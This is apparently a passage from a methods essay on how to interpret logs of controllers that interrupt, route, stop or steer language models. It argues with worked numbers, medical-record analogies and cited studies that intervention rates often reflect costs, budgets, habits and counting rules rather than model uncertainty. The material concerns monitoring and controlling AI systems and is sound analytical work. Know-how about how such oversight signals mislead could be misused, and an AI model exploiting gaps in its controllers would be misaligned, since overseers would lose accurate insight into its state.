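A controller needs information to intervene well, but a rough proxy for the model's state can supply it. Suppose a model works on 1,000 problems with one decision point each, and is uncertain at 200 of them. Interrupting the model raises its chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points if it is uncertain, and doesn't change that chance otherwise. Each interruption carries a penalty equal to the value of 0.02 right answers. Suppose also that 200 of the decision points follow a long paragraph, and that the model is uncertain at 160 of those.

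| Whom the program interrupts | Interruptions | Uncertain points reached | Right answers gained, less cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points at random | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| Every long paragraph | 200 | 160 | 12 |
| Every uncertain point | 200 | 200 | 16 |

A program that measures only paragraph length gets three-quarters of the benefit of perfect detection. If the controller learns this rule early in training, the four additional correct answers per 1,000 problems that perfect detection would give may be too small a reward for it to learn anything better. If the link between length and uncertainty later disappeared, the log would not show the change.

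If a controller beats a matched random control, its choices correlate with the gain from intervening. To see why, let C be 1 when the controller intervenes and 0 when it doesn't, and let G be the gain from intervening at that point. The controller's average gain is E[C × G], where E means the average over decision points. A matched random control's average gain is E[C] × E[G]. The difference is the covariance of C and G. Whether the controller's choices also correlate with the model's uncertainty depends on how uncertainty and gain are related.

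### Intervene when the expected gain exceeds the cost

The best possible controller responds to the gain too. Let x stand for everything the controller receives at a decision point. Write V₀(x) for the expected value of its objective if it leaves the model alone and V₁(x) for the expected value if it intervenes, before subtracting the cost k of intervening. The expected gain is G(x) = V₁(x) − V₀(x). If a(x) is 1 where the controller intervenes and 0 elsewhere, its average result is

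E[ V₀(x) + a(x) × (G(x) − k) ]

The controller's choice has no effect on V₀(x), and the controller can set a(x) separately for each x. The average is therefore highest if the controller intervenes (a(x) = 1) wherever the expected gain G(x) is greater than the penalty k, and does not intervene (a(x) = 0) wherever G(x) is less than k. If the controller will have later chances to intervene, V₀ and V₁ have to include their value.

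Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove this rule for cascades, where it is best to pass an input on when the second model's probability of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty k for doing so. A cap on the intervention rate leads to the same rule, with k set at the level that just uses up the allowance. They also show that a wrong choice loses the difference between G(x) and k, which is very little where the two are nearly equal. Training therefore does little to make the controller accurate there.

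The model's state affects this rule only through the gain. Let p be the probability, given x, that the model is uncertain. Let g₁ be the expected gain if it is uncertain and g₀ the expected gain if it isn't. Then

G(x) = g₀ + p × (g₁ − g₀)

If interruptions help equally whether or not the model is uncertain, g₁ − g₀ is zero and an optimal controller ignores uncertainty, even if it could easily detect it. If interruptions help more when the model is confident, perhaps because it is about to commit to a wrong answer, the controller intervenes less often as uncertainty rises. This may be one reason Wen and colleagues' controller intervened less often on harder problems.

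### Escalating a query to a stronger model

For routing, we can calculate the gain exactly. Suppose a controller knows how difficult each query is and can *escalate* it, meaning send it to a strong model instead of a weak one. The Rasch model, from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each query a difficulty d on the same scale. The probability of a right answer is σ(θ − d), where σ(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model has an even chance of answering correctly when the query's difficulty equals the model's ability.

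With ability θ₁ for the strong model and θ₂ for the weak one, the gain from escalating is

G(d) = σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

The table sets θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0.

| Difficulty d | Weak model succeeds | Strong model succeeds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 0.04 |
| −1 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.04 |

The gain is largest when the query's difficulty d is midway between the two models' abilities, θ₁ and θ₂. At the peak, a small increase in difficulty reduces both models' chances of success equally, so the two S-curves have the same slope there. The slope of σ depends only on the distance from its centre, so d must be equally far from θ₁ and θ₂. The gain is small on very easy queries because the weak model already succeeds on nearly all of them. It is also small on very hard queries, where the strong model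 is about seven times as likely to succeed but still fails more than 95% of the time.

If the penalty for escalating a query equals the value of 0.2 correct answers, the controller escalates queries with difficulties between about −1.15 and 3.15, where the weak model has a 4% to 76% chance of answering correctly. It does not escalate easier queries, which the weak model usually gets right, or harder ones, which it nearly always gets wrong.

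An analyst who takes "left alone" to mean "competent" can therefore be badly wrong. Suppose that a third of the queries have difficulty −3, a third 1 and a third 5, and that the controller escalates only the middle third. The weak model would solve 27% of the escalated queries and solves 48% of those it keeps. This difference fits the analyst's reading, but the 48% averages near-certain success on the easy queries and near-certain failure on the hard ones. If the easy queries are replaced with more of difficulty 5, the escalation rate is still one-third, but the weak model solves under 1% of the queries it keeps. It now does worse on those than it would on the escalated ones, even though the controller, its rule and its intervention rate have not changed.

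The controller also responds to changes in the strong model. If the strong model's ability rises from 2 to 4, the gain at difficulty 5 rises from 0.04 to 0.26, and the controller begins to escalate those queries. The log then has more escalations, although the weak model's ability has not changed.

Benchmark data show the same pattern. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* ranks queries by the share of 26 models that fail them, then compares escalating different fifths of the ranking. Accuracy was 6.3 percentage points (±3) higher when the second-hardest fifth was escalated than when the hardest fifth was. The paper gives this as one reason commercial routers respond so little to difficulty.

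Interventions on a single system can follow the same curve. In the Rasch model, moving from the weak model to the strong one adds a fixed amount, θ₁ − θ₂, to the logarithm of the odds of success. Anything else that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, such as a helpful prompt, also has its largest effect at intermediate chances of success. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reports this pattern in people. It analyses experiments that randomly assigned reminders to renew financial aid among more than 53,000 students at New York community colleges. Sending reminders to the students least likely to renew did very poorly. The best policy gave priority to students with intermediate chances, so it would be wrong to infer that the students it chose were those most at risk of not renewing. A model with a constant effect on the log-odds described the effects well. In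 one year, reminding everyone would have raised early renewals by 6.4 percentage points from 37%, and Athey and colleagues estimate that reminding a well-chosen half would achieve about 75% of that increase.

### Stopping a chain of reasoning

By the same rule, a controller that decides how long a model reasons should stop the reasoning when the computation saved is worth more than the accuracy that further reasoning would add.

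Suppose that further reasoning costs as much as 0.03 right answers are worth, and consider three runs.

| Run | Chance of a right answer now | Chance after more reasoning | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has finished | 96% | 97% | Stop |
| The model is halfway through | 50% | 75% | Continue |
| The model is stuck | 6% | 7% | Stop |

A stop can mean that the model has its answer or that more thinking would not help, and the log records the same action in both cases. Even when a run is known to be stuck, the stop does not show how confident the model is. The model may be wavering between several wrong answers or fixed on one. Problems far beyond the model's ability can produce many early stops, which a reader could easily mistake for signs of confidence.

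The penalty for computation and the controller's planning horizon also affect when it stops. If the penalty rose to 0.3, the controller would do best to stop the halfway run too, even though the model would be no surer than before. And if the next 100 tokens would add nothing but the next 2,000 would expose a mistake, a controller that plans only 100 tokens ahead stops, while one that plans 2,000 ahead continues.

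### When the simple reading holds

The simple reading, that more interventions mean more of the state, is reasonable when the gain from intervening rises steadily with the state, the cost is about the same everywhere, and the controller follows the gain closely. For cascades, Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a rule based only on the first model's chance of being right makes the best choices if ranking inputs from lowest chance to highest also ranks them from largest gain to smallest.

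This happens if the second model is equally reliable on every input. If it is right 95% of the time, the gain is 5 points where the first model has a 90% chance of being right, 45 points where it has a 50% chance and 90 points where it has a 5% chance. Escalation then picks out the inputs on which the first model is weakest. Inferring the first model's confidence from escalation also requires assuming that it is less confident where it is more often wrong.

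The second model need not perform equally well on every query. In the Rasch case, the gain rises with difficulty until difficulty reaches the midpoint of the two models' abilities. With abilities of 0 and 8, it rises up to difficulty 4, where the weak model solves only about 2% of queries. The simple reading is therefore safest when the second model is much stronger than the queries require. For stopping, the equivalent is a set of problems that the model can nearly always solve in the time available, because few runs get stuck.

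Jitkrittum and colleagues also describe cases where the condition fails. A specialist second model may do worse than the first outside its subject, so the best controller escalates by subject and leaves many low-confidence inputs with the first model. If some of the reference answers are random errors, neither model can beat chance on those inputs, so escalating them gains nothing even though the first model is unlikely to be marked right.

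The engineer can find out which situation applies to model B by measuring the gain. At each of many randomly chosen decision points, the engineer lets B finish 100 times without an interruption and 100 times with one. The uninterrupted runs show how uncertain B was, and the difference in success rate between the two sets estimates the gain. That estimate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so the engineer needs to average over many points with similar uncertainty. If the gain rises with uncertainty across the whole range, frequent interruptions are a plausible sign of uncertainty. If it rises and then falls, an interruption suggests moderate uncertainty, and no interruption could mean either very low or very high uncertainty.

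## Other causes of the pattern and how to test for them

Even if interruptions help B most when it is unsure, something other than confidence may explain the gap between A's 10% and B's 30%. The controller's settings, its tendencies and the way the log counts decisions all affect the rate. Medical researchers have studied this problem on a large scale, because hospital records also log decisions about something the decision-maker can only partly observe.

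### Hospital records as intervention logs

When a doctor orders a laboratory test, the hospital stores the order and, later, the result. The order resembles a controller's intervention because someone who had seen the patient decided on it. The result measures the patient directly. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well each predicts whether a patient will be alive about three years later. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of test.

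For 233 of those kinds of test, patients who had the test survived at a different rate from patients who did not, even after adjustment for age, sex and race. The researchers then compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the weekday and the gap since the patient's last test of the same kind. For 174 kinds of test, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. For 118 of those 174, the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

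Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am were less likely to survive (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%) count at 4 pm, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Survival also varied with the time since the previous count. It was 78.9% among patients who had a normal count less than a day after another count, but above 95% even for patients with abnormal results when the previous count was at least a year old.

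The orders therefore contain information about patients that the results lack, but they also reflect hospital routine. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, explains that hospitals take blood in the early morning so that results are ready for ward rounds three or four hours later. An order at that hour may be unrelated to how ill the patient is. Ordering a test was associated with lower survival for 211 of the 233 tests and with higher survival for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests, typical of routine check-ups. Agniel and colleagues add that a prediction model built on such data might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, because other hospitals work differently.

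Someone who reads an intervention log is like someone who sees a doctor's orders without the test results. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) had a neural network predict death in hospital from basic facts about each patient and admission, plus the hospital's charges for the first day, which list what the staff did but contain no measurements of the patient. The network's AUC was 0.89. AUC is the probability that a predictor scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A published model with full medical records had reached 0.95. The two models used data from different hospitals, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that medical prediction models may owe much of their success to what clinicians already suspected.

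This dependence can make a predictor look better than it is. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) examined a widely used commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 77,582 hospital stays, the model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made up to the moment a patient met the official criteria for sepsis. When the researchers counted only predictions made before staff had begun to test for sepsis or treat it, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. These earlier predictions were also based on less data, which may explain part of the fall. The equivalent mistake with model B would be to measure its uncertainty after an interruption and treat that uncertainty as the reason for the interruption.

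### Rewards, budgets and menus

A difference in running costs could produce the engineer's figures. Suppose an interruption makes either model write about 300 extra tokens, and the controller's reward subtracts their price. If B costs a third as much to run as A, an interruption of B needs only a third of the expected gain to be worthwhile. The log would then contain many interruptions of B that bring only small improvements, and the interruption rate would shift as soon as a price changed.

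A faulty reward can be harder to recognise. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained controllers that choose what kind of step an AI agent takes next, such as asking the user a question or looking something up. On simulated retail and airline tasks, the controllers chose to hand the task off at all 6,771 decisions. The training labels were at fault, though a reader of that log might conclude that the agent was incompetent or that the controllers had learned nothing. To score each possible action, the researchers had copied the conversation, forced the action and let the conversation continue for a fixed number of turns. But the benchmark gives zero to any conversation that has not ended on its own, and handing off was the only action that ended one. A choice that never varies strongly suggests that something other than the model's state determines it.

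With a fixed budget, the controller's interruption rate on one model depends on the other models it handles. Suppose the controller may interrupt at 20% of all paragraph ends, and A and B write equally many paragraphs. Rates of 10% on A and 30% on B then use up the budget. If the company replaces B with a model that gains less from interruptions, A's rate will rise, although A has not changed. A budget can also hide a real change, since the total would stay at 20% even if both models became unsure twice as often. An analyst can recognise an overall budget by a total that stays at the same round number from week to week. A limit per problem leaves many problems with exactly the maximum number of interruptions, and few interruptions near the end of long runs.

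The available actions also affect the pattern. The interrupting program has only one instruction, so the log records the same event whether it was used for an arithmetic slip, a misread question or a real loss of confidence. The available actions can also differ between decision points. In the main experiment of *Agents' Last Doubt*, the agent could ask the user a question at 1,028 of 1,036 decision points but could make an irreversible change at only 218. A fair rate for irreversible changes includes only those 218 points.

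### A habit of intervening

Some controllers intervene almost everywhere. *MetaCLASS* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) tested language models as tutors that coach a student's thinking instead of explaining the mathematics. At each turn the tutor picks one of eleven moves, such as asking about the student's plan or suggesting a diagram. One move is to stay silent and let the student work. The test set has 1,015 conversations and gives a correct move for each of their 7,711 turns.

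Silence was the correct move at 41.7% of turns, more than any other move, but four large models chose it at only 6.6%, even though they were told to make silence about 35% to 50% of turns. A tutor that picked moves at random would have stayed silent at 9.1% of turns. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before it answers did best, staying silent at 29.0% of the turns that called for silence, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary version.

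The four models intervened at 88.5% of the turns where silence was correct and, by subtraction, at about 97% of the others. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1, so an intervention by such a tutor is almost worthless as evidence that the student needed it. Silence is better evidence, because it was nearly four times as likely at turns where it was correct. A habit of intervening appears in a log as a high intervention rate that barely differs between easy and hard problems, or between models.

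A language model planned and wrote each conversation, and the moves labeled correct come from its plans, so a human teacher might disagree with some of them. More than one move may also be reasonable at a given turn. But the models also fell far short of the target in their instructions, and that finding doesn't depend on the labels. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar attribute the habit to instruction tuning, the training that makes models respond helpfully to requests. This is plausible, but they did not compare models with and without that training.

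### How the log counts decisions

Suppose a controller treats two models, C and D, alike, intervening at 10% of decision points in mathematics and 40% in science, but the models divide their work differently between the two subjects.

| Model | Rate in mathematics | Rate in science | Share of decision points in mathematics | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 40% | 80% | 16% |
| D | 10% | 40% | 20% | 34% |

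D's overall rate is twice as high only because D does more science. The mix of tasks can also reverse a comparison. If the controller intervened on C at 15% of points in mathematics and 45% in science, C would have the higher rate in both subjects, but its overall rate of 21% would still be lower than D's. To correct for the mix, the engineer calculates each model's rate within each subject, then averages those rates using the same subject weights for both models. With equal weights, C and D in the table both have a rate of 25%. The correction works only for differences that the engineer has recorded, and the two models' mathematics tasks may contain different shares of easy and hard problems.

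Models A and B worked on the same problems, but they can still divide their paragraphs differently among them. Suppose half the problems are hard, and the program interrupts at 5% of paragraph ends on easy problems and 35% on hard ones, whichever model is writing. If A writes five paragraphs on every problem, its interruption rate is 20%. If B writes five on each easy problem and 20 on each hard one, its rate is 29%. Calculating a rate for each problem first and then averaging over problems gives 20% for both.

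Hospital data have the same imbalance. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that severely ill surgical patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones, so an analysis that counts every result equally gives the sick far more weight. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reduces a related bias by capping how many sequences of results each patient contributes, and an engineer could likewise cap the decision points per problem. Weighting can also change the direction of a finding. Liu, Jiao and colleagues tried several rules for limiting their controller's interventions, and three of them raised the agent's average score in the original analysis but lowered it when every family of tasks counted equally.

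The placement of decision points can also mislead. The program can interrupt only at the end of a paragraph, and each model's style determines where its paragraphs end. Suppose each model writes 6,000 words and the program interrupts it six times, but A's text has 60 paragraphs and B's has 20. The rates per paragraph are then 10% and 30%, the same as the engineer's figures, even though the program interrupts both models once per 1,000 words.

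Decisions made at paragraph ends may also oversample certain kinds of moment. If B starts a new paragraph mainly when it changes its approach, its paragraph ends are a sample of its least settled moments. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a medical example in which blood glucose in critically ill patients seemed to vary over 24 hours. Researchers first attributed the variation to the body clock, but later work traced it at least partly to more frequent sampling of the sicker patients. The engineer can check for such effects by counting interruptions per 1,000 words, or by having the program make its decisions at fixed intervals instead of at paragraph ends.

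### Earlier interventions that change later states

Late in a run, the controller is partly responding to the results of its own earlier actions. If an interruption makes B doubt a correct answer, B's next paragraph may be hesitant, and the controller may interrupt again. One unnecessary interruption could lead to five, and a reader of the log would take them as five signs of doubt in B.

Training can make this worse, as the main experiment of *Agents' Last Doubt* shows. In its test environment, an agent completes tasks with software tools and a simulated user. To measure each action's value, the researchers copied the environment at each decision point, forced one action for a single turn and let the agent finish alone. Doing this for every possible action at all 1,036 points gave 3,115 labels. Each label is the value of one intervention with no others after it. In use, the controller can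 intervene again at the next decision point, and the labels don't cover that case.

When the controller stayed active throughout each task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, and the agent's score was 0.071 lower than when it worked alone. On kinds of task absent from training, the score was 0.191 lower. The researchers then added a rule under which the controller hands back control for the rest of the task once it has proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. The override rate fell to 23%, and the score was 0.034 higher than when the agent worked alone, though this gain might not carry over to other kinds of task. The agent and the trained controller were the same in both conditions, so the drop from 93% to 23% is not evidence that the agent's ability changed.

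The labels were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the labelling, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Even a controller that matched one set of labels perfectly would often fail to match the next, so a single choice it makes is weak evidence about the agent's situation.

If earlier interventions cause later ones, the intervention rate should rise after the first one in a run. But a hard problem would produce the same rise by causing both the first intervention and the later ones. To avoid this ambiguity, the engineer can use only the decision points up to and including each run's first intervention, since no earlier intervention can have affected them. The engineer then compares A and B by how soon the first intervention comes.

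### Predicting the choices without the model's state

The easiest test of these explanations uses only the log. The engineer trains a simple classifier to predict the controller's choices from the prompt, the source of the problem and the length of the text so far, and tries it on new problems. If the classifier is almost always right, the model's state can explain little about the choices that these features don't already explain. If it does poorly, the choices may depend on the model's state or on something else the engineer left out.

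A router can match its rivals using only surface features of the query, without detecting anything about the state of the models it chooses between. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Without Embeddings*, built such a router from 128 text patterns that measure features such as punctuation, capital letters and formal notation. It has no access to any model's activations. On four benchmarks, the models it chose averaged 76.43% accuracy, against 76.41% for the best router that used a neural network to represent the query and 73.50% for always using the best single model. The neural routers may not rely on the same patterns, but according to *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, a query's source alone explains a substantial share of the choices in 13 of 14 commercial router settings.

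Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, address the same problem in predicting a model's factual errors from its hidden activations. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can do well just by recognising the subject. It can also learn that a model has at least an even chance on questions with two options. The paper estimates the contribution of information about the model itself by subtraction:

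contribution of the model's state ≈ accuracy with question and state − accuracy with the question alone

The engineer can similarly predict interruptions from the surface features, then add a measurement of B's uncertainty and check how much the prediction improves. The improvement only approximates the contribution of uncertainty, because the two kinds of information overlap. For example, an unsure model may write longer paragraphs, which would make length a symptom of uncertainty as well as a rival explanation. Good predictions from surface features therefore weaken the claim about B without refuting it.

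### Swapping the controller or the model

The next test keeps the models and changes the controller. If a second controller also intervenes about three times as often on B as on A, the difference probably comes from the models, though they may still differ only in style. If the second controller intervenes equally often on both, the pattern probably comes from the first controller. In one comparison by Liu, Jiao and colleagues, their controller overrode an agent at 19% of decision points, while two rules adapted from other papers overrode the same agent at every point. The log from their controller would give a very different impression of the agent than the log from either rule. The agreement between the two rules adds little evidence, because both use the same two signals. A second controller is most informative when its inputs and training history differ from those of the first.

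The engineer can then keep the controller and change the model, preferably to one whose state is already known. An easier version is to have another program rewrite A's text in B's style, without altering the reasoning, and give the result to the controller. If the rate rises from 10% towards 30%, the controller is responding to style, but if it stays at 10%, style is probably not the cause. If the rate is the same for every model the engineer tries, the likely cause is a budget or a habit.

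Liu, Jiao and colleagues ran a stricter test in which only the relevant fact changed. They built 24 pairs of situations in which the agent lacked a piece of information. In one situation of each pair, the agent could look the information up, and in the other, only the user knew it. The controller should have preferred looking it up in the first and asking the user in the second, but it ranked looking it up above asking in both situations of every pair. Its decision to look something up was therefore not evidence that the agent could find the information that way.

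### Varying the cost

Changing the penalty for intervening, or any other setting that affects how often interventions happen, shows how much of the intervention rate comes from that setting. *Agents' Last Doubt* varied only the number of identical proposals after which the controller handed back control. The score changes in the table are relative to the agent working alone.

| Identical proposals before handing back | Rate, development tasks | Change in score | Rate, new kinds of task | Change in score |
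|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | +0.038 | 9.6% | +0.036 |
| 3 | 19.2% | +0.036 | 20.1% | +0.023 |
| 4 | 30.8% | +0.035 | 31.6% | +0.004 |
| 5 | 43.9% | +0.012 | 41.8% | −0.007 |

The rate rose more than fourfold while the agent and the trained controller stayed the same. At each setting, the rate was nearly the same on both sets of tasks, although at the higher settings the interventions helped much less on the new tasks. The rate therefore depended mainly on the setting and hardly at all on how useful the interventions were.

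For A and B, the engineer should compare the rates at several penalties. If B's rate is higher at every penalty, the choice of penalty does not explain the gap. But the order might reverse as the penalty grows. The program might interrupt A at 10% of points and B at 30% with a small penalty, but A at 8% and B at 4% with a large one. B would then have many points where an interruption helps slightly, but fewer than A where it helps a lot, and which model seems to need more interruptions would depend on the penalty. If the rates don't change with the penalty, a budget or a habit probably determines them.

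### Randomising the interventions

If the program beats a matched random control, its choices correlate with the gain from intervening. If it does no better than the control, it may have no useful information about B, or it may detect uncertainty in a setting where uncertainty does not affect the gain. A tie therefore means that the program's success can't be used as evidence about B's state, but it does not overrule a direct measurement of that state. In practice, none of the six commercial routers in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost.

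A good controller may be only slightly better than the control, so a small experiment can miss the difference. Liu, Jiao and colleagues compared their controller with a schedule that intervened at almost the same rate, 23%, but always with the same kind of action. The controller raised the agent's score by 0.028, and the schedule raised it by 0.008. The interval for the difference, −0.004 to 0.044, included zero, and a repeat of the experiment was also inconclusive. The researchers therefore credit the improvement to the whole system and not to the controller's choice of actions.

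The most informative test randomises a known share of the controller's decisions. At 5% of B's decision points, chosen at random, the program records what it would have done, then tosses a coin to decide whether to interrupt. With 20,000 decision points, this gives about 1,000 random decisions. Suppose the results are as follows.

| What the program would have done | Decisions | Right answers with an interruption | Right answers without one | Gain |
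|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | 300 | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| Leave alone | 700 | 76% | 75% | 1 point |

The program would have chosen the points where an interruption helps most. The column without interruptions also shows that B is less likely to succeed at those points without one. You can't learn this from an ordinary log, because the program would have interrupted B there. If the two gains were equal, the program's choices would be unrelated to the gain. With about 150 runs on each side of the first comparison, the 12-point gain has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the engineer would want a longer log before relying on it.

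The coin flip also leaves about 150 points where the program would have interrupted B but did not. The engineer can measure B's uncertainty at those points and compare it with B's uncertainty at points where the program would not have interrupted. The engineer can then estimate the hit rate and the false alarm rate without the interruptions affecting the measurements.

To test whether interruptions lead to more interruptions, the engineer can randomly assign whole runs to two equal groups. In the first group, the program works normally. In the second, it stops interrupting after the first time but keeps recording when it would have interrupted. If it interrupts at 30% of the later points in the first group and would have interrupted at 15% in the second, earlier interruptions caused about half of the later ones in the first group.

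## Controllers that steer a model while it generates

Researchers have used steering controllers to conclude that some models need more control on some tasks, that a task is complex, and that a model without reasoning training can already reason. Each conclusion depends partly on how many interventions the controller made or how many different kinds it used. That number can be informative only if it could vary, and in some studies the designers fixed it.

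### Rates that the designers set

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) compared rules for choosing which tokens to steer. They steered two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, toward less toxic, more fearful or sadder text. For each model and aim, the rules added the same steering vector at the same strength and differed only in when they added it. One rule measures how far the activations already point in the desired direction and steers if that score is below a threshold. Two others depend on the model's uncertainty about the next token, and another steers at random.

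The researchers adjusted each rule's threshold, or the equivalent setting, on a separate set of prompts so that every rule would steer the same share of tokens. On new prompts, all the rules stayed within 4 percentage points of the target. With a target of 50%, the rates ran from 48% to 53% across both models and all three aims. If one model's text had been much more toxic than the other's, its threshold would have been different, but the rate would still have been about 50%. The rate therefore contains no information about the model, though the threshold and the positions of the steered tokens can.

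Fixing the rate makes the effects easy to compare. At the smallest budgets, the rules based on the direction of the activations changed the text two to three times as much as the random rule or the rules based on uncertainty. The uncertainty rules also worked one token late, because the model's probabilities for a token are available only after the point where steering happens. An analyst who assumed that a good controller steers wherever the model is unsure would have misread the logs of the most effective rules in this study.

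A designer can also make the trigger depend on the model's uncertainty. In *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a controller promotes words such as "However" to make a model's reasoning more varied during training. It acts only at the end of a sentence, and only if the next-token probabilities are spread out beyond a threshold. An intervention is then direct evidence that the model was uncertain about the next token, which may have little to do with uncertainty about the answer. The threshold also changes over time, so a rise in the intervention rate doesn't necessarily mean the model has become less certain.

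### MetaCtrl's actions and reward

MetaCtrl, the controller that Wen and colleagues trained, has neither a budget nor a built-in trigger. It is a language model with four billion parameters that regulates a separate reasoning model. The reasoning model writes its first paragraph undisturbed. After that paragraph, and after each later one that ends in a full stop or a question mark, MetaCtrl chooses one of four actions:

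- *Continue* adds nothing.
- *Fast think* inserts a request to keep only the essential steps and avoid repetition.
- *Skip think* inserts a request to solve the problem directly, with as little reasoning as possible.
- *Stop think* inserts a statement that the reasoning is sufficient and a request to give the conclusion briefly.

All three interventions prompt the model to reason less. None prompts it to check a step or try another method, so a reader can't tell from the log whether the model needs help. When the researchers added an action that prompts a check, the controller cut less text and the answers were less accurate.

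MetaCtrl receives the problem and the reasoning text, but no token probabilities or activations. In the tests, the reasoning model always wrote its most probable next token. Its text therefore depended only on the problem and the earlier interventions, and two logs for the same problem would differ only because MetaCtrl samples its choices at random.

For each training problem, the researchers ran the system eight times and scored each run on its answer and length. A wrong answer scored −1 regardless of length. A right answer scored 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5, in proportion to how short the run was compared with the other correct runs. For example, if three runs gave right answers after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they scored 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Training then made the actions in runs with above-average scores more probable.

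This reward encourages MetaCtrl to intervene more on easy problems, regardless of the model's confidence. If all eight answers to a problem are right, their scores differ only because of length, so training favours whatever shortens the text. If some are wrong, avoiding an error adds at least 2 points, while shortening the text adds at most 0.5. If all eight are wrong, they score the same, so the controller learns nothing from that problem. Its behaviour on problems the model can't solve therefore carries over from problems the model sometimes solves.

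### What MetaCtrl's rates depend on

The researchers tested this pattern on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems graded from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the reasoning model, MetaCtrl chose "continue" at 65.8% of decision points on level 1 and 77.2% on level 5, so its intervention rate fell from 34.2% to 22.8%. Before MetaCtrl was trained, it chose "continue" at 0.6% of decision points on level 5, an intervention rate of 99.4%. The reasoning model and the problems were the same before and after training, so the drop from 99.4% to 22.8% is not evidence that the reasoning model became more confident or more capable.

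"Stop think" fell from 15.0% of MetaCtrl's choices on level 1 to 5.0% on level 5, but some of that drop may come from measuring stops as a share of all decisions. If every run contained exactly one stop, the share would be one divided by the number of decision points per run. Runs with about seven decision points on level 1 and 20 on level 5 would then produce both percentages, even if MetaCtrl were equally likely to end every run.

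Two runs that Wen and colleagues print in full show the same effect. In the first, the problem is to count the handshakes when six witches each shake hands with ten sorcerers, and MetaCtrl made three choices (continue, skip and stop). In the second, the problem is to find a sum of powers of a complex number, and MetaCtrl made six choices, including one "fast think" and a final "stop think". Each run contained two interventions, but the intervention rate was 67% in the first and 33% in the second because the second had twice as many choices.

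These runs also show that a stop doesn't always mean the same thing. On the problem about complex numbers, MetaCtrl stopped the reasoning just after the model had written the right answer, −1. On the handshake problem, it stopped the reasoning after the model had described the two groups but before the model had multiplied six by ten. The model's final answer was right in both runs. Inferring from "stop think" that the model had found its answer would be correct for the first run but, judging by the text, wrong for the second.

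The researchers also applied MetaCtrl to four models that were not used to train it. They report its intervention rates for two of these, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The next table compares the rates for these two models and the DeepSeek model with each model's accuracy on its own. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME 2024 contains 30 problems from a mathematics competition.

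| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone, GPQA | Intervention rate, GPQA | Accuracy alone, AIME | Intervention rate, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32.8% | 30.8% | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.5% | 34.2% | 63.3% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.6% | 38.1% | 70.0% | 13.2% |

MetaCtrl's intervention rate rises with the model's accuracy on GPQA but falls with it on AIME. An analyst who had only the AIME figures could conclude that MetaCtrl intervenes more often on weaker models, while the GPQA figures alone could suggest the opposite. Neither trend is strong evidence, because only three models were tested, and three numbers in random order rise or fall steadily a third of the time. On MATH-500, the rates show no clear trend (24.1%, 26.0% and 24.5%), although accuracy rises from 85.2% to 93.4%.

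The difference between the two benchmarks is more consistent. All three models have higher intervention rates on GPQA, possibly because long reasoning matters less there. When Qwen3-14B was prompted to skip its reasoning, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 30.0% on AIME but only from 58.6% to 50.5% on GPQA. The other two models also lost more accuracy on AIME. A controller rewarded for shortening the output should therefore intervene more on GPQA. But this doesn't explain the differences between models. Skipping the reasoning on GPQA lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by about 8 points and the DeepSeek model's by 3.5, yet MetaCtrl intervened more on Qwen3-14B.

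Another possible reason is that MetaCtrl was trained only on mathematics. Before training, it intervened almost everywhere on the hardest MATH-500 problems. If training reduced its interventions mainly on mathematical text, it may still intervene more often on questions about chemistry or biology. Training a second controller on science questions would test this. If that controller intervened much less often on GPQA, the high rate would result from MetaCtrl's training and not from a property of the models.

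### Other controllers and other rewards

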